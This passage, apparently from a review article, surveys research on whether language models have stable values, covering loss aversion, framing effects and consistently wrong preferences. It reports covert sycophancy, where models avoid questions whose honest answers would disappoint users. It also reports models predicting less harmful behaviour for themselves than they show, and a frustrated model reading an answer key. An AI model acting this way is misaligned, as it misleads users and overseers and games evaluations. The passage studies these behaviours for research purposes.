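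In another experiment, the researchers gave the models summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the effect in the summary, the more loss-averse the models' choices were, even though the research described it as a bias. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some may have taken this as a request to choose like the people in the study. Still, the result raises the possibility that models learn biases partly from the scientific literature about them, rather than from ordinary writers' choices or raters' judgments.

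To separate the influence of raters from that of pretraining, researchers could tune copies of one base model on ratings from people with different measured biases. If models copy their raters' biases, a model tuned on loss-averse raters should become more loss-averse than one tuned on raters who seek gains. If the bias comes from pretraining alone, the two models should not differ. Developers would then know whether to try to reduce the bias by changing the raters or the pretraining data. In either case, removing a bias could also change a value that the model holds only because of that bias.

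### What raters approve of

Shapira and colleagues think preference training pushes models toward behavior people approve of and away from what people actually do. If so, the shift should be strongest where the two differ, and models should favor approved behavior even when it conflicts with accuracy or usefulness.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models could choose which of two questions to answer, and all of them avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With other features equal, models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time. The paper calls this covert sycophancy because a user who sees only the chosen answer can't tell that the model avoided the other question.

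Other preferences in the same study are harder to trace to approval. Models chose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. Training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so it seems unlikely to teach them to avoid such work. Models also strongly preferred questions the researchers had built from what models write when they can write about anything. The researchers think training objectives don't explain this taste, but these questions may have been better written than the real ones, and models preferred well-written questions.

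Models can shift toward normative answers without being trained on human approval. Reasoning training rewards answers that a program can check, and the models closest to maximizing expected payoff in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* were reasoning models. The inference that a shift reflects what raters approved of is more convincing for fairness or politeness, where raters' opinions are the standard, than for probability and logic.

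Training may also teach a model to describe approved behavior without making it behave that way. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Their predictions for AI systems in general had a higher correlation, 0.16.

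The models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic AI agent, even when they could see the exact test questions. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject, so its predictions didn't help identify the subjects where it actually would. The most advanced models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Asking a model whether it holds a value is therefore a poor way to find out, particularly when one answer sounds better than the other.

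If training teaches a model to seek approval, its values should hold best in situations like those the raters saw. Developers should check most carefully the cases where the approved answer differs from the right one, such as when an honest answer will disappoint the user.

### Wording effects in models and people

People who think models only respond to cues can point to large effects. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the researchers asked. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt contained a cue about pleasure instead of one about practical use. Some of these cues are good reasons to choose the premium product, since it makes sense to spend more on a special treat. Paying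 with a gift card instead of a checking account is a weaker reason, but it still raised premium choices by 36%.

All of the models in that study shifted in the same direction as people. If such shifts proved that a model has no values, they would prove the same about people. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, most people chose the risky program when the wording mentioned deaths and the certain one when it mentioned lives saved. Nobody concludes that these people don't care whether others live or die. Both programs have the same expected number of survivors, so caring about lives doesn't determine the choice, and the wording can influence it.

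*Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people, like language models, often state preferences that differ from what they choose in real settings. We credit people with values anyway because we see other evidence, such as what they give up for a cause and whether they correct themselves when someone points out a contradiction. The human case shows that sensitivity to wording is compatible with having values, but not that language models have them.

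A better test is whether wording still matters when one option is much better than the other. Suppose the probability that a model chooses option A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v + f)}}$$

Here v is how much more the model values A than B, and f is the push from the wording, which is 1.1 when the wording favors A and −1.1 when it favors B. For a model that responds only to cues, v is always zero. The table compares it with a model that also values the outcomes:

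| How much better A is | Values and cues: wording favors A | Values and cues: wording favors B | Cues only: wording favors A | Cues only: wording favors B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (v = 0) | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Slightly better (v = 1) | 89% | 48% | 75% | 25% |
| Much better (v = 3) | 98% | 87% | 75% | 25% |

The models look identical when the options are equally good, as they usually are in framing problems. They differ when one option is better, and the difference grows with that option's advantage.

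Some existing results look like those of a model with values. The order of the options decided GPT-4o's choice between money and a car only when the two were close in value. Trhlik and colleagues found that the kind of writing task considerably changed how strong preferences were but left the overall rankings similar. But a cue can also outweigh everything else, as the answer format did in Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no moral judgments.

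The fact that people also show framing effects doesn't excuse every such effect in models. Cheung and colleagues found that switching between "yes" and "no" changed chatbots' moral advice at least twice as much as it changed people's. A company using a model for decisions could increase the difference between two options until the wording stopped affecting the model's choice. It would then know how large a difference the model can reliably recognize, which is more useful than knowing only that framing affects it.

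### Values that are consistently wrong

Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting an AI system to act on its own requires its values to be both coherent and reasonable, and coherent values aren't necessarily reasonable. A utility function that fitted GPT-4o's choices well implied that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If such a preference held in every context and affected the model's actions, it would be more dangerous than an erratic one.

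Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a model makes the wrong choice 20% of the time at random, taking the majority of nine independent answers cuts the error rate to about 2%. If it always makes the wrong choice in one kind of case, the majority will also be wrong in that case, and every copy of the model will make the same error.

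Training a model to be consistent can make it worse if it starts with the wrong values. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani showing that such training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones. A developer could first check the model's answers against an independent standard, then train for consistency only where the answers are acceptable. Where people reasonably disagree, as they do about religion, the developer would also have to decide whether the model should have a consistent position at all.

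Even good values may not hold after a difficult conversation. Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, without steering it or changing its instructions. The model expressed more frustration and became more likely to break rules, reading an answer key 38 percentage points more often. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. Most of the preference tests would not detect such a change because they start each question in a fresh conversation. Testing the same choices after a run of successes and after a run of failures would show whether a model's values depend on its recent performance.
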